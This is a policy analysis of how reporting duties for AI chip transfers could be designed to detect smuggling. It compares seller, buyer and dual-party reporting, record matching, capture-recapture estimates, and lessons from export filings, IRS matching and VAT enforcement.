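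Under BIS's rule, a US seller could keep responsibility for licensing in a routed export. But the rule made the seller the exporter "except in certain routed transactions", and some exporters, freight forwarders and foreign companies thought this meant that the seller had to let the buyer take over licensing in every routed export. BIS proposed to reword the sentence and to replace its version of "routed export transaction" with a new term, "Foreign Principal Party Controlled Export Transaction". The January 2025 version of the regulation still contained the old sentence.

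In 2017 the Census Bureau asked for public comment on its half of the rules. It listed eleven pieces of information that a filing might require but that the rules made no party responsible for providing. These included the indicator that marks an export as routed and the vehicle identification number or product ID, which is probably the nearest thing on the form to a chip's serial number. According to FreightWaves, the bureau received 53 comments raising more than 200 distinct topics and questions, and an official hoped to publish new rules by the end of the following year.

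That did not happen. In April 2024 a Commerce Department official called the delay "so disappointing", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Census Expecting Progress on Routed Export Rule, Still Studying Country Origin Requirement* (2024). In August 2025 the Census Bureau again agreed that the routed rules needed changing, but put the change off to a later pair of rules that it and BIS would have to publish together. The March 2026 version of the Census regulations still notes that the two agencies' requirements differ and that the paperwork for an export therefore does not have to match.

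The Census Bureau's *Combating the Fear of Routed Export Transactions* (2017) advises sellers to protect themselves by asking to do the filing if possible. Otherwise, the seller should ask the agent for the filing number, the date of export and a copy of the seller's own information as the agent filed it. The seller can then check that the agent copied this information correctly, but has no right under this rule to see whom the agent named as the final recipient.

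This evidence shows confusion, but not how many exports went unreported because each side expected the other to file. Export filings are also simpler than chip transfers in one respect, because they cover a single departure from the United States, not a series of resales abroad. Still, a chip rule that let the parties choose who reports, or required whoever "initiates" the deal to report, would invite the same arguments among small foreign resellers, which are less likely than a US freight forwarder to have a compliance department.

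### One missing report in a chain of four owners

This example shows how one unreported sale affects each kind of register. A is a US manufacturer, B is a distributor in Singapore, C is a reseller and D operates a data centre. A sells a server to B on 1 March, B sells it to C on 1 April, and C sells it to D on 1 May. Nobody reports the sale from B to C. The table assumes that whoever must report the other two sales does so on the day of the sale, and that the authority enters each report as it arrives.

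| Date of sale | Real owner afterwards | Listed owner if only sellers report | Listed owner if only buyers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | B | B, because A reported | B, because B reported |
| 1 April | C | B, because B failed to report | B, because C failed to report |
| 1 May | D | D if C reports, otherwise B | D if D reports, otherwise B |

Both registers list the same wrong owner throughout April, but the authority is better off if the seller had the duty to report. If an inspector visits B on 15 April and asks to see the server, B no longer has it and has not reported selling it. B has therefore broken the rule, and the inspector has found the company responsible.

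If buyers have the duty to report, B can say that it sold the server to C and that C should have reported the sale. This may be true, but a distributor that sent the server to China could make up C and say the same thing, and the inspector would have to work out which had happened. If only sellers report, then until something goes wrong the register always names the company that owes the next report, because that company is the listed owner, whereas a buyer's report has to come from a company that the authority may never have heard of.

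If only one of the two companies is honest, a reporting duty on one side works only if it falls on the honest company. If B is honest and C is a shell company that avoids filing, a seller-only duty would have prevented the gap, because B would have reported the sale and put C's name in the register. If B is selling servers off the books to an honest C, a buyer-only duty would have prevented the gap, because C would have reported the purchase.

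Journalists' reporting on chip smuggling mostly fits the first pattern. Grunewald and Fist note that most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed said they used overseas shell companies. The reporting also hints at the second pattern. One smuggler told The Information that he obtained thousands of chips from large server makers thanks to "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. A sales representative helping a smuggler might still file an accurate-looking report that names the shell company as the buyer.

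If the sale on 1 May is reported, the register again correctly shows who has the server, and C's sudden appearance as the seller reveals that an earlier report is missing. That depends on C being willing to name D. Suppose D is in China and the sale is illegal. A seller-only duty would then require C to report its own offence, and a buyer-only duty would require a report from D, whom BIS's investigators cannot reach. Neither is likely to file, and B remains the listed owner until someone checks. If B had to report its sale to C, BIS can penalise B for the missing report even if C has vanished. If only C had to report that sale, B has broken no reporting rule, and BIS can get nothing from B except the name of a customer that may no longer exist.

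## How does matching two reports expose a missing one?

If both B and C had to report the sale of 1 April and only one did, that report would put the sale on record and show that the other company had not filed. The authority would need only one of them to file, and it would not have to guess in advance which one was honest.

To expose a missing report, the authority has to pair the two reports of each transfer, among many thousands, and pick out any report without a counterpart. Matching also shows where two reports disagree. The comparison of Malaysian and Chinese customs records used yearly totals, so it revealed a gap of about $3.2 billion but did not identify any particular shipment. Matching item by item links each gap to a serial number and the names of two companies.

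### Pairing the reports

European Union law has such a procedure for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or oil. In many cases both parties must report the contract to a trade repository, a company that collects these reports for regulators. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 10.6.2022 supplementing Regulation (EU) No 648/2012* (2022) sets out how repositories must compare the two reports. Most of the steps in this comparison would work for chips with some changes.

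The authority first chooses a key, the information it uses to look for the other party's report of the same transfer. EU repositories search for a transaction identifier, a code that should be the same on both reports, together with the identities of the two parties. An accelerator already has a serial number, which the seller and the buyer can each read off the device without agreeing on anything beforehand.

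A serial number identifies a device, though, not a sale. If A sells a server to B in May and B sells it to C in June, four reports contain the same number, and the authority needs the parties' names to sort them into two pairs. If B instead sells the server back to A, and A later sells it to B again, only the dates distinguish A's two sales to B.

The authority should pair reports by serial number, and use names and dates only when several reports share the same number. Suppose A reports selling a server to B, while C reports buying the same server from A. If the serial number and both names had to match, the authority would pair neither report and think two others were missing. Matching on the serial number alone pairs these two reports and shows that they disagree about the buyer, which is a much better lead.

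The next step is to put the fields into a common form. One company may write a serial number with hyphens and another without, and a spreadsheet may delete the zeros at the start. "Private Limited" and "Pte Ltd" mean the same thing in a Singaporean company's name. The EU avoids most problems with names by using standard company codes. When a merger or other restructuring changes a company's code, the repository replaces the old code in the reports on all affected contracts. Without a similar arrangement for chips, a takeover of one distributor could produce thousands of mismatches between reports about who bought its servers.

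After pairing the reports, the authority compares the remaining fields, allowing small differences in some. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2022) lists the fields and marks which have a tolerance. Prices and the time of the deal may differ slightly, but the contract type and expiry date must match exactly. The "direction" field must be opposite in the two reports, since one party bought what the other sold. The EU began with fewer fields so that unreconciled contracts would not pile up. According to Mondaq's *When do validations kick in for certain EMIR Refit fields*, the second phase adds 61 fields, of which 39 must match exactly and 22 allow some tolerance.

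Matching chip reports would take fewer comparisons, but it would have to allow for small differences between the dates. Under the draft regulation by Grunewald and Fist, the seller gives only expected dates. A buyer reporting a delivery would know the actual date, which could be a week or two later if customs held up the shipment.

The authority then has to wait until both deadlines have passed. The draft sets each deadline at the end of the month after the transfer date, so the two can fall a month apart. If the seller dates a transfer 29 July, when it ships the server, its report is due by 31 August. If the buyer dates it 4 August, when the server arrives, it has until 30 September. Until then, an unmatched seller's report may mean only that the buyer has not filed yet. When a contract fails to reconcile, EU repositories try again on the next working day, and they stop trying 30 days after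 the contract is no longer outstanding.

Once the deadlines have passed, the authority can sort the results. In this invented example, the authority allows the dates to differ by ten days:

| Server | Seller's report | Buyer's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | A sold it to B on 3 May | B bought it from A on 5 May | Matched |
| 0002 | A sold it to B on 3 May | C bought it from A on 5 May | Disagreeing about the buyer |
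| 0003 | A sold it to B on 3 May | None | Seller-only |
| 0004 | None | B bought it from A on 5 May | Buyer-only |
| 0005 | None | None | Not visible to the authority |

The seller-only result for server 0003 has several possible explanations. B may have received the server and failed to report it. The server may have gone missing on the way. Or A may have sent it somewhere else and put B's name on the form, as the reseller in the earlier example did when it reported a sale to a real university. If both parties had to report, the university would not file a report because it hadn't bought anything, and the missing report would give the authority a reason to call the university.

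If only buyer B reports a transfer, seller A may be selling servers without reporting them, or B may have named the wrong supplier. Either way, the authority knows whom to ask and about which machine, but not yet who is at fault.

The sorting also depends on knowing who had to file. EU repositories try to reconcile a contract only if both parties had to report it. If a dual-party rule copied the threshold in the Grunewald and Fist draft, some reports would have no match even though everyone had obeyed the rule. For example, a distributor that sold 150 servers in three months, 50 to each of three customers, would be over the limit of 100 items, while each customer would be under it. None of the distributor's 150 entries would have a match.

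### When the serial number is wrong

If one party mistypes a serial number, the seller's and buyer's reports of the same transfer will not match, and each will seem to be missing its counterpart. The authority can still pair them by checking how well the other fields agree, a method called probabilistic record linkage.

The standard method for matching records comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics. It uses two probabilities for each comparison between records. The probability of a given result, such as two names agreeing, is *m* if both records describe the same event and *u* if they describe different events. A high ratio of *m* to *u* is evidence that the records describe the same event.

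Suppose two leftover reports name the same seller and buyer and give dates a few days apart, but their serial numbers differ by one character. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Result of the comparison | *m* (same transfer) | *u* (different transfers) | *m*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers differ by one character | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| Sellers agree | 95% | 5% | 19 |
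| Buyers agree | 95% | 1% | 95 |
| Dates are within ten days | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If the four results are independent, the authority can multiply the ratios, which gives about 325,000. (Fellegi and Sunter add the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent.) Two reports of one transfer would be about 325,000 times as likely to produce this combination of results as reports of two different transfers.

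The odds that these reports belong together are lower than that, because most possible pairs don't. With 1,000 leftover reports on each side, a random pair has at best about a one in 1,000 chance of being right, so the odds for this pair are roughly 325 to one in favor of a match. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, finds the method easier to interpret when its results are expressed this way, as the probability of a match given the evidence.

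Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence that two reports describe the same transfer than agreement on a common one. Ignoring errors, Fellegi and Sunter's formulas give a ratio of 1 divided by the value's share of the records. If one distributor makes 40 percent of all sales, agreement on its name gives a ratio of only 2.5. For a reseller with 0.1 percent of sales, the ratio is 1,000. A field that one party left blank has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't affect the result.

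The authority then sets two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper one and leaves pairs below the lower one unlinked. Pairs in between are "possible links", which a person has to review. Linking two unrelated reports is the worse mistake for a chip register, because it can hide two missing reports at once. Failing to link two matching reports causes a false alarm, which wastes an investigator's time. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any acceptable pair of error rates, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest pairs for people to review. In practice someone still has to choose the thresholds, which *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls a subjective process.

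Checking every possible pair between two files of 100,000 records each would take 10 billion comparisons, so the method usually compares records only within "blocks" that share some feature, such as the first letters of a surname. A chip authority could use the product model, but it would then never compare two reports of the same transfer if one party had entered the wrong model.

Chip sales violate the independence assumption. A distributor might send 50 servers with consecutive serial numbers to one customer on the same day. Any two of them have the same seller, buyer and date, and their serial numbers may well differ by one character, so the table above would give reports of two different servers the same high score. Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage would still work well when this assumption failed, provided the files contained enough identifying information, but within a batch of identical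 servers, only the serial number distinguishes one from another.

If most of the batch matches exactly, the remedy is fairly easy. When 49 of the 50 servers have been matched and one report is left on each side, those two reports almost certainly belong together. The original method would miss this because it evaluates each pair separately and, as *Analysis of Linked Files* points out, often links several records to the same one. The authority would have to add a rule that each report can be matched to only one other.

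### Ten thousand transfers

Suppose 10,000 transfers take place in three months. Sellers report 90 percent of them and buyers report 80 percent, and whether one party reports a transfer is unrelated to whether the other does. Suppose also that nobody makes a mistake on the form, although in reality mistakes would make many unmatched reports false alarms.

| | Buyer reported | Buyer did not report | Total |
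|---|---|---|---|
| Seller reported | 7,200 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Seller did not report | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The 7,200 matched transfers are 90 percent of 80 percent of the total, and the other three figures follow in the same way.

If only sellers had to report, the authority would learn of 9,000 transfers but would not know which sellers had failed to file. With reports from both sides, it learns of 9,800. That is only 800 more transfers for 8,000 extra filings, but the authority can now identify most of those who failed to file. The buyers' reports expose 800 of the sellers' 1,000 omissions, and the sellers' reports expose 1,800 of the buyers' 2,000.

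A company's risk of being caught therefore depends on how often its trading partners file. Here, 80 percent of buyers report, so a seller who doesn't report has an 80 percent chance of being exposed. Tax agencies use the same pressure on workers whose employers report their wages. But a dishonest chip seller can choose a buyer who won't file, which breaks the assumption that the two parties act independently.

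### Estimating what neither party reported

Comparing reports can't find the 200 transfers that neither party reported, but the authority can estimate how many there are if it makes some strong assumptions.

The reasoning starts with the buyers' 8,000 reports. Sellers also reported 7,200 of those transfers, or 90 percent. If sellers are just as likely to file when the buyer doesn't, then they reported 90 percent of all transfers, including the ones nobody knows about. The sellers' 9,000 reports are therefore 90 percent of the total, and the total is 10,000. As a formula:

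*N* = (seller reports × buyer reports) / matched reports = (9,000 × 8,000) / 7,200 = 10,000

Biologists had used the same arithmetic to count wild animals, by catching and marking some and then counting how many of a second catch had marks. In 1949, C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming applied it to births and deaths. *Estimating Hidden Events* (Hazra, 2015) retells their study of Singur, a rural district near Kolkata, which used one list from the local registrar and another from investigators who went from house to house. They estimated that there had been more births and deaths than the two lists together contained.

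Hazra also derives a shortcut for estimating how many transfers neither party reported, which is the seller-only count times the buyer-only count, divided by the matched count. Here that is 1,800 × 800 / 7,200, or 200. His formula for the standard error gives about 17 transfers, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the total is narrow, running from 9,967 to 10,033.

The confidence interval is reliable only if the assumptions hold. Suppose sellers and buyers agreed to hide another 300 transfers. The true total is then 10,300, and 500 transfers are missing from both sets of reports. But the authority still has 9,000 sellers' reports, 8,000 buyers' reports and 7,200 matches, so its estimate is still 10,000. The confidence interval is still 9,967 to 10,033, which does not contain the true total. The estimate would be the same if the parties had hidden 30,000 transfers.

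The hidden transfers break the independence assumption because the seller and the buyer both stay silent about them. When one party is more likely to file if the other does, more reports match than would under independence, so the formula's estimate is too low. The authority can't detect this dependence from the reports. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) calls the assumption "impossible to verify" with the data used for the estimate.

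The estimate can also be too low when nobody conspires. Suppose large companies make 8,000 transfers among themselves, and each side reports 95 percent of them. Small companies make another 2,000, and each side reports only 30 percent of those. Within each group, the two parties file independently.

| | Seller reports | Buyer reports | Matched | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
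| Large companies | 7,600 | 7,600 | 7,220 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Small companies | 600 | 600 | 180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both groups pooled | 8,200 | 8,200 | 7,400 | 9,086 | 10,000 |

The reports cover 9,000 different transfers, so 1,000 are missing. The pooled calculation puts the number missing at only 86, because the large companies' good record dominates it. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives the right answer. Chandra Sekar and Deming recommended dividing the data into similar groups in this way. Wolter (1983), in *Coverage Error Models for Census and Survey Data*, notes that they called the error "correlation bias", but he thinks the name is slightly misleading because the error comes from differences between people, not from one list's effect on the other.

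A chip authority could group transfers by company size, country or stage in the sales chain, but the estimates become unreliable in small groups. If a group has no matched reports, the basic formula requires dividing by zero. Statisticians often use a modified formula, the Chapman estimator, but Schlattmann, Maruotti and Boehning warn that it too may be biased in small samples. Grouping also can't reveal the 300 transfers that buyers and sellers agreed to hide, since they don't appear in any group's figures.

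The Bureau of Justice Statistics made an estimate of this kind for killings by US police, using two lists for the years 2003 to 2009 and 2011. The lists had 1,681 killings in common, while 1,939 appeared only on one list and 1,704 only on the other. The shortcut formula gives 1,966 killings on neither list. The bureau worked with subgroups and estimated 2,103, for a total of 7,427.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, argued that the true number was probably higher. In 26 states, one of the lists relied solely on news reports, and a killing that attracts reporters may also be more likely to get onto the other list. Measuring this dependence requires at least three lists, so Lum and Ball used measurements from five other countries that had them. They estimated a total of about 10,000 killings, with roughly half on neither list.

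Chip designers' warranty records or inspection results could serve as a third list. They would help correct for companies that are careless about paperwork. They would be less useful for smuggled chips, because a smuggler who avoids filing reports also has reason to avoid inspections and warranty claims.

Matching errors push the estimate in the other direction. If the authority fails to recognise 5 percent of the 7,200 true pairs, the matched count drops to 6,840 and the estimated total rises to 10,526, although there are only 10,000 transfers. A seller's report of a sale that never happened also raises the estimate, because it has no matching buyer's report. The usual method assumes perfect linkage, but *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) describes a way to estimate the linkage errors and the missing records together, without people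 checking pairs by hand.

I would not let an authority publish such a figure as an estimate of smuggling.

Matching mostly counts ordinary failures to file, and it is more useful for locating them than for counting them. In the example with two groups, sellers reported 180 of the 600 transfers that small buyers reported, so the authority can infer that small sellers report 30 percent of their transfers and send its auditors to them.

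### Checking each sale against the last one

Serial numbers allow another check, called the continuity check, which works even if only one party has to report each sale. The next company to report selling an accelerator should be its last reported owner. If a different company reports the sale, at least one earlier report is missing.

In the earlier chain, where nobody reported B's sale to C, the authority discovers the gap when C reports its own sale to D. It doesn't know how many sales it missed, because B may have sold the server to someone else who then sold it to C. If only buyers report, the authority can find the same gap from D's report, as long as the form asks D to name its supplier.

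EU repositories run a related check on derivatives reports, rejecting any that modify a contract nobody has reported before or that would change the parties to a contract already on file. A chip authority should instead accept a report that doesn't match its records and investigate it, since C's report may be the only evidence that B no longer has the server.

The check can also raise false alarms. With a deadline of up to two months, C's report may arrive before B's even if both companies file on time. The authority must therefore order the reports by sale date and wait until B's deadline has passed before drawing any conclusion.

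The larger weakness is that the check depends on a later sale. Suppose B sells the server to C on 1 April 2027 without reporting the sale, and C resells it on 1 April 2030. Under a seller-only duty with the deadline in the Grunewald and Fist draft, C's report is due by 31 May 2030, when B may have closed down. Under a dual-party duty, C must report its purchase by 31 May 2027, so the authority can question B three years sooner about the missing report.

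With the filing rates used above, the chance that the authority notices B's missing report is as follows:

| Rule | If C later sells the server | If C never sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller-only | 90%, after C's sale | 0% |
| Dual-party | 80% by the first deadline, 99.6% after C's sale | 80% by the first deadline |

The 99.6 percent comes from three chances to notice the gap: C's report of its purchase, C's report of its sale, and D's report of its purchase. The authority misses the gap only if all three are absent, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent. The real detection rate would probably be lower, because a company that doesn't report buying a server is less likely to report selling it.

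The continuity check can reveal even a sale that neither party reported, if someone reports a later sale of the same server. This may happen when the owners forgot the paperwork, but it is unlikely when the server has gone to a forbidden buyer in China, who has no reason to report anything to BIS.

How much the second report adds therefore depends on how many transfers are final. In the earlier example of a manufacturer with five distributors, fifty resellers and a thousand customers, only 55 of the 1,055 sales are followed by another sale. The check does better when counted by server, since each server is sold three times and only the third sale is final. But that third sale delivers the server to the company that will use it. If that company keeps the server until scrapping it, its report of the purchase is the only filing that can reveal the reseller's failure to report.

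## How well has matching worked for taxes?

Tax agencies have matched two records of the same payment for decades. In the United States, whoever pays a worker, a saver or an investor usually has to file an information return, which reports the amount and the recipient to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Employers report wages on Form W-2, while banks, brokers and businesses that hire freelancers use versions of Form 1099. The recipient gets a copy and then files a tax return. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 3.5 billion information returns for tax year 2018, about two-thirds of them from brokers.

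### From a mismatch to a notice

*Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's yearly Data Book, describes two programs that use these forms. One, the Automated Underreporter program, compares them with tax returns. If a bank reports paying a customer $900 in interest and her return shows none, the computer adds the case to a pool of mismatches. The Tax Adviser described the next steps in 2009. Technicians choose cases from the pool and review them. If they can't explain the difference, the IRS sends a CP2000 notice, which proposes a new tax bill. A taxpayer who disagrees has to prove that the IRS is wrong.

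The other program, Automated Substitute for Return, covers people who filed no return. The IRS prepares a return for some of them from the payers' forms and charges tax based on it. This is the closest tax equivalent to finding a missing transfer report, because one party's filing reveals that the other filed nothing. The IRS closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal 2025 and assessed nearly $2.9 billion.

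Timing limits what either program can prevent. According to GAO, the IRS did not load most information returns for 2018 into its main database until late May or early June, weeks after the 15 April deadline for personal tax returns. By then it had paid many refunds. Congress had made the deadline for wage forms earlier, moving it to 31 January, and GAO found that the earlier forms helped the IRS stop at least $1.8 billion in invalid refunds. Smuggled chips are harder to recover than refunds, and the Grunewald and Fist draft would allow up to two months for a report.

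The underreporter program has both grown and shrunk. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the program's assessments rose from $4.24 billion in fiscal 2006 to $7.84 billion in fiscal 2013. The table combines later figures from the 2019 edition of the IRS's *Compliance presence*, GAO's *Tax Enforcement* and the 2025 Data Book. The last column shows assessments divided by the number of cases.

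| Fiscal year | Cases closed | Additional assessments | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 1.9 million | Almost $6.7 billion | About $3,500 |
| 2022 | 1,582,131 | $8.7 billion | About $5,500 |
| 2025 | 987,460 | $5.9 billion | About $6,000 |

The number of cases roughly halved while the average amount per case rose. The IRS may be choosing larger cases, though inflation must explain some of the increase.

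The program's revenue, meaning money received rather than tax assessed, was $3.9 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $4 billion two years earlier, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarises a TIGTA report. That is about 4 percent of all IRS enforcement revenue. The IRS identifies much more tax per case through audits. It closed about half as many audits as underreporter cases that year and recommended $26.8 billion in extra tax, or about $54,000 per audit. But a notice based on two forms presumably costs far less than an audit.

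These totals also leave out the no-change rate, the share of cases that end with no change to the tax, so they don't show how often matching bothers people who did nothing wrong. GAO's *Tax Administration* found in 1991 that over half of all underreporter cases for tax years 1982 to 1988 were unproductive. At the Fresno service centre, problems with the computer matching caused about 32,000 of the 61,000 unproductive cases for 1987. Staff screened cases by hand, so every unproductive case took staff time but did not necessarily lead to a letter.

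The letters themselves seem to have been more reliable. The title of a 2008 TIGTA audit gives its main finding, *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct; However, Additional Oversight Is Needed*. The auditors blamed inexperienced staff and weak management for a higher rate of inaccurate notices. Neither audit is a good guide to today's error rate, but together they suggest that a person should review a mismatch before the authority accuses anyone.

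Following up on mismatches takes staff, and the IRS has often had too few. TIGTA's *Case Selection Processes Result in Billions of Dollars in Potential Employer Underreported Tax Not Being Addressed* examined 137,272 discrepancies in employers' filings for 2013. The IRS had worked on only 17 percent of them. The rest represented more than $7 billion in potential underreported tax, and the IRS had not consistently picked the largest cases first. BIS has six export control officers for most of Asia, so it would have to be even more selective about which unmatched reports to pursue.

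### A payer is not a trading partner

The IRS can usually treat a W-2 as more reliable than the worker's own tax return. The employer doesn't save any income tax by hiding the worker's wages, and it has a good reason to report them, since it deducts them from its own profit. Under a dual-party duty to report chip transfers, by contrast, the seller and the buyer are both parties to the transaction, and either may have something to hide.

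The comparison also runs mostly in one direction. The underreporter program is designed to find taxpayers who reported too little income or claimed too many deductions, not employers that forgot to file a W-2 for a worker who declared her wages. Most information returns concern services, investments or wages. Congress passed a rule in 2010 that would have covered businesses' purchases of goods, but repealed it before it took effect.

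A closer analogue is IRS Form 8594. When a company buys a business, or a group of assets that amounts to one, the buyer and the seller generally must both attach this form to their tax returns. Each identifies the other, gives the date and total price, and divides the price among seven classes of assets, from cash to goodwill (the value of the business beyond its identifiable assets). The IRS can compare the two forms, just as a chip authority could compare two transfer reports.

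The buyer often wants to assign more of the price to equipment, because it can usually deduct the cost of equipment quickly. The seller often wants to assign more to goodwill, because it may pay a lower tax rate on that gain. If they have agreed in writing on how to divide the price, the law generally holds both to it, so many pairs of forms should match.

The buyer and seller disagree about how to describe the sale, not whether it happened. The buyer needs the purchase on record to claim its deductions, and the seller knows this. The IRS's yearly enforcement highlights don't include figures on how often one of the two forms is missing or the two conflict. The best parallel in US tax law for requiring both parties to report a chip transfer therefore provides little evidence of how well that requirement would work.

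### What taxpayers leave out

The underreporter program's modest revenue has two possible explanations. Matching may fail to find much hidden income, or it may work so well that few people try to hide income their bank has already reported. The IRS's estimates of what taxpayers leave out seem to favour the second. IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Years 2020 and 2021* (2023) gives these rates, based on the years 2014 to 2016:

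| Who else reports the income | Typical example | Net share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| The payer reports it and withholds tax | Wages | 1% |
| The payer reports it but does not withhold tax | Interest and dividends | 6% |
| Hardly anyone | Profits of one-person businesses | 55% |

For each type of income, the IRS adds up everything taxpayers understated, subtracts everything they overstated, and divides by the total they should have reported. If taxpayers should have reported $100 million, but some understated their income by a total of $60 million and others overstated theirs by a total of $5 million, the rate is 55 percent. Business income can be negative, so the IRS ignores the minus signs when it adds up the correct amounts.

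These are still the latest measurements. The IRS has since projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, of which $539 billion comes from underreporting. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. But the projection assumes people report their income as accurately as they did in 2014 to 2016 (IRS, *Tax Gap Projections Methodology*, 2024). The IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

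The drop from 55 percent to 1 percent can't be attributed to matching alone, because it includes the effect of withholding. An employer sends part of each wage to the IRS before the worker files a return, so the worker has less to gain by leaving wages off it. Comparing the middle row's 6 percent with the 55 percent removes the effect of withholding, but the two figures still cover very different kinds of income.

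A sole proprietor, who runs an unincorporated business alone, pays tax on profit, so the owner could exaggerate expenses even if every client reported every payment. Part of the 55 percent therefore concerns numbers that no client could check. People who want to hide income may also prefer cash businesses, in which case their choice of work explains part of the difference. And an honest worker who copies a figure from her W-2 is less likely to make a mistake than a plumber who adds up a year of receipts, even if nobody compares the records.

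The 55 percent also depends on an uncertain adjustment. The IRS starts with audits of randomly chosen returns, then estimates what its best examiners would have found if they had done all the audits. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this nearly doubles the estimate of individual underreporting, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors it raises the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion, so more than half of the $80 billion is income tax that the examiners didn't find. IRS officials told GAO they don't know whether the adjustment is too high or too low.

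Even the boundaries between the rows are vague. GAO noted in its 2020 report that the IRS had given no scale for deciding whether reporting was "substantial", "some" or "little". GAO says that third-party reporting and accurate returns are closely correlated. It also reports IRS officials' view that taxpayers are more honest when they know the IRS has the information. That is plausible but needs better evidence than the table.

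### Audits in Denmark and notices in Ecuador

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Henrik Kleven and four colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and left the rest alone. The auditors found that taxpayers had hidden about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties had reported, compared with roughly 40 percent of the income that no third party had reported.

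The following year, the authority sent a random selection of taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither had a significant effect on declarations of income that third parties also reported, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it. Many of the taxpayers had both kinds of income, so the difference can't be only that honest people have jobs and dishonest people have businesses.

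The researchers could randomise audits and letters, but not which income third parties reported, so some of the difference may come from the nature of the income. Denmark also fills in third-party amounts on the tax return in advance, so a taxpayer who wants to hide that income has to delete a figure the authority has just shown her. This deters evasion much more than comparing the figures months later, and it probably prevents careless mistakes too.

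Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their returns showed less revenue than other sources had reported. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal (2017) studied these notices as a natural experiment in *Dodging the Taxman*. Firms that changed their returns raised their reported revenue, and they matched the authority's figure if the notice gave it. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they reported.

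Under that pattern, a firm with a gap of $100,000 would report an extra $100,000 of revenue and $96,000 of new costs. Its taxable profit would rise by $4,000, so at a tax rate of 25 percent it would owe $1,000 more, not $25,000. The authority could check the revenue against other records but had no comparable check on the costs.

A chip company could respond to a notice in the same way. Suppose a seller reports delivering 40 servers to a reseller that has filed nothing, and the authority asks the reseller why. The reseller could apologise, file the missing purchase reports and add that it has since scrapped 25 of the servers and lost the others in a flood. The two reports of the sale would now match, but the servers could be in China. Matching would have corrected the record of the sale, but it couldn't expose a lie about what happened to the servers afterwards, because only the reseller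 reports that.

A chip rule therefore needs some check when accelerators are removed from the register. For example, the authority could ask for a recycler's report on each scrapped accelerator or inspect the remains. Without such a check, better detection of missing purchases might mostly lead owners to report more accelerators as destroyed in accidents.

### Why buyers help enforce VAT

Value-added tax (VAT) is a closer comparison to the chip trade, because it involves companies that sell goods to one another. The seller charges VAT on each sale and owes it to the government. A buyer that is also a VAT-paying business can subtract the tax it paid on its purchases from the tax it owes on its sales, but it needs an invoice from the seller to do so.

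In an invented example with a 20 percent VAT, A sells a server to B for $300,000 plus $60,000 VAT, and B sells it to C for $350,000 plus $70,000 VAT. A owes $60,000, less any credit for its own purchases. B owes the $70,000 it collected from C minus the $60,000 it paid to A, or $10,000.

If A tries to keep the $60,000 by not reporting the sale, B will still report the purchase to claim its credit, and a tax agency that compares the two companies' returns will find a credit without a matching payment. A could ask B not to report the purchase either, but B would then owe the full $70,000 on its own sale. A would have to pay B at least $60,000 to make up for the lost credit, which is all that A would save. Together they would gain nothing by hiding this one sale, and they would risk a penalty.

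VAT is self-enforcing only when the buyer can use the credit. If C is a private customer who can't claim one, C has no reason to insist on an invoice. B can then sell the server without recording the sale, and if A has also hidden its sale, A and B together avoid the full $70,000. The credit can also lead businesses to report purchases they never made. An agency that received only buyers' reports would have trouble telling an invented purchase from a sale the seller had hidden.

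Dina Pomeranz tested this mechanism with two experiments in Chile (*No Taxation without Information*, 2015). In the first, the tax authority randomly chose about 100,000 of more than 400,000 firms and sent them a letter suggesting that they were under closer scrutiny. The letter raised the median VAT payment by roughly 8 percent. Firms responded mainly by declaring more sales to final consumers. Declared sales to other businesses, which already left a paper trail, hardly changed.

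The second experiment involved about 5,600 small firms that the tax authority suspected of evasion. The authority warned a random half of them that an audit was coming. Pomeranz found that the warned firms' suppliers began paying more VAT, but the warned firms' customers did not. A supplier whose customer is about to show its purchase records to an auditor has good reason to declare those sales.

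This is the most useful tax result for chips. It suggests that a seller can become more honest when someone might check the buyer's records, even if nobody has threatened to audit the seller. The experiment compared randomly chosen groups, so differences between kinds of income can't explain the result. But Chilean firms already had invoices and a tax reason to keep them. Pomeranz varied only the threat of an audit, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen if a government introduced buyers' reports where none existed.

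### Do chip buyers and sellers want different things?

A plain reporting duty gives chip companies no credit for filing. Whether their interests conflict depends on who is dealing with whom:

| Deal | What the seller wants | What the buyer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller, honest buyer | To spend little time on the form | The same |
| Honest seller, smuggler's shell company | A record that it sold the chips, if this protects it | No record, or a misleading one |
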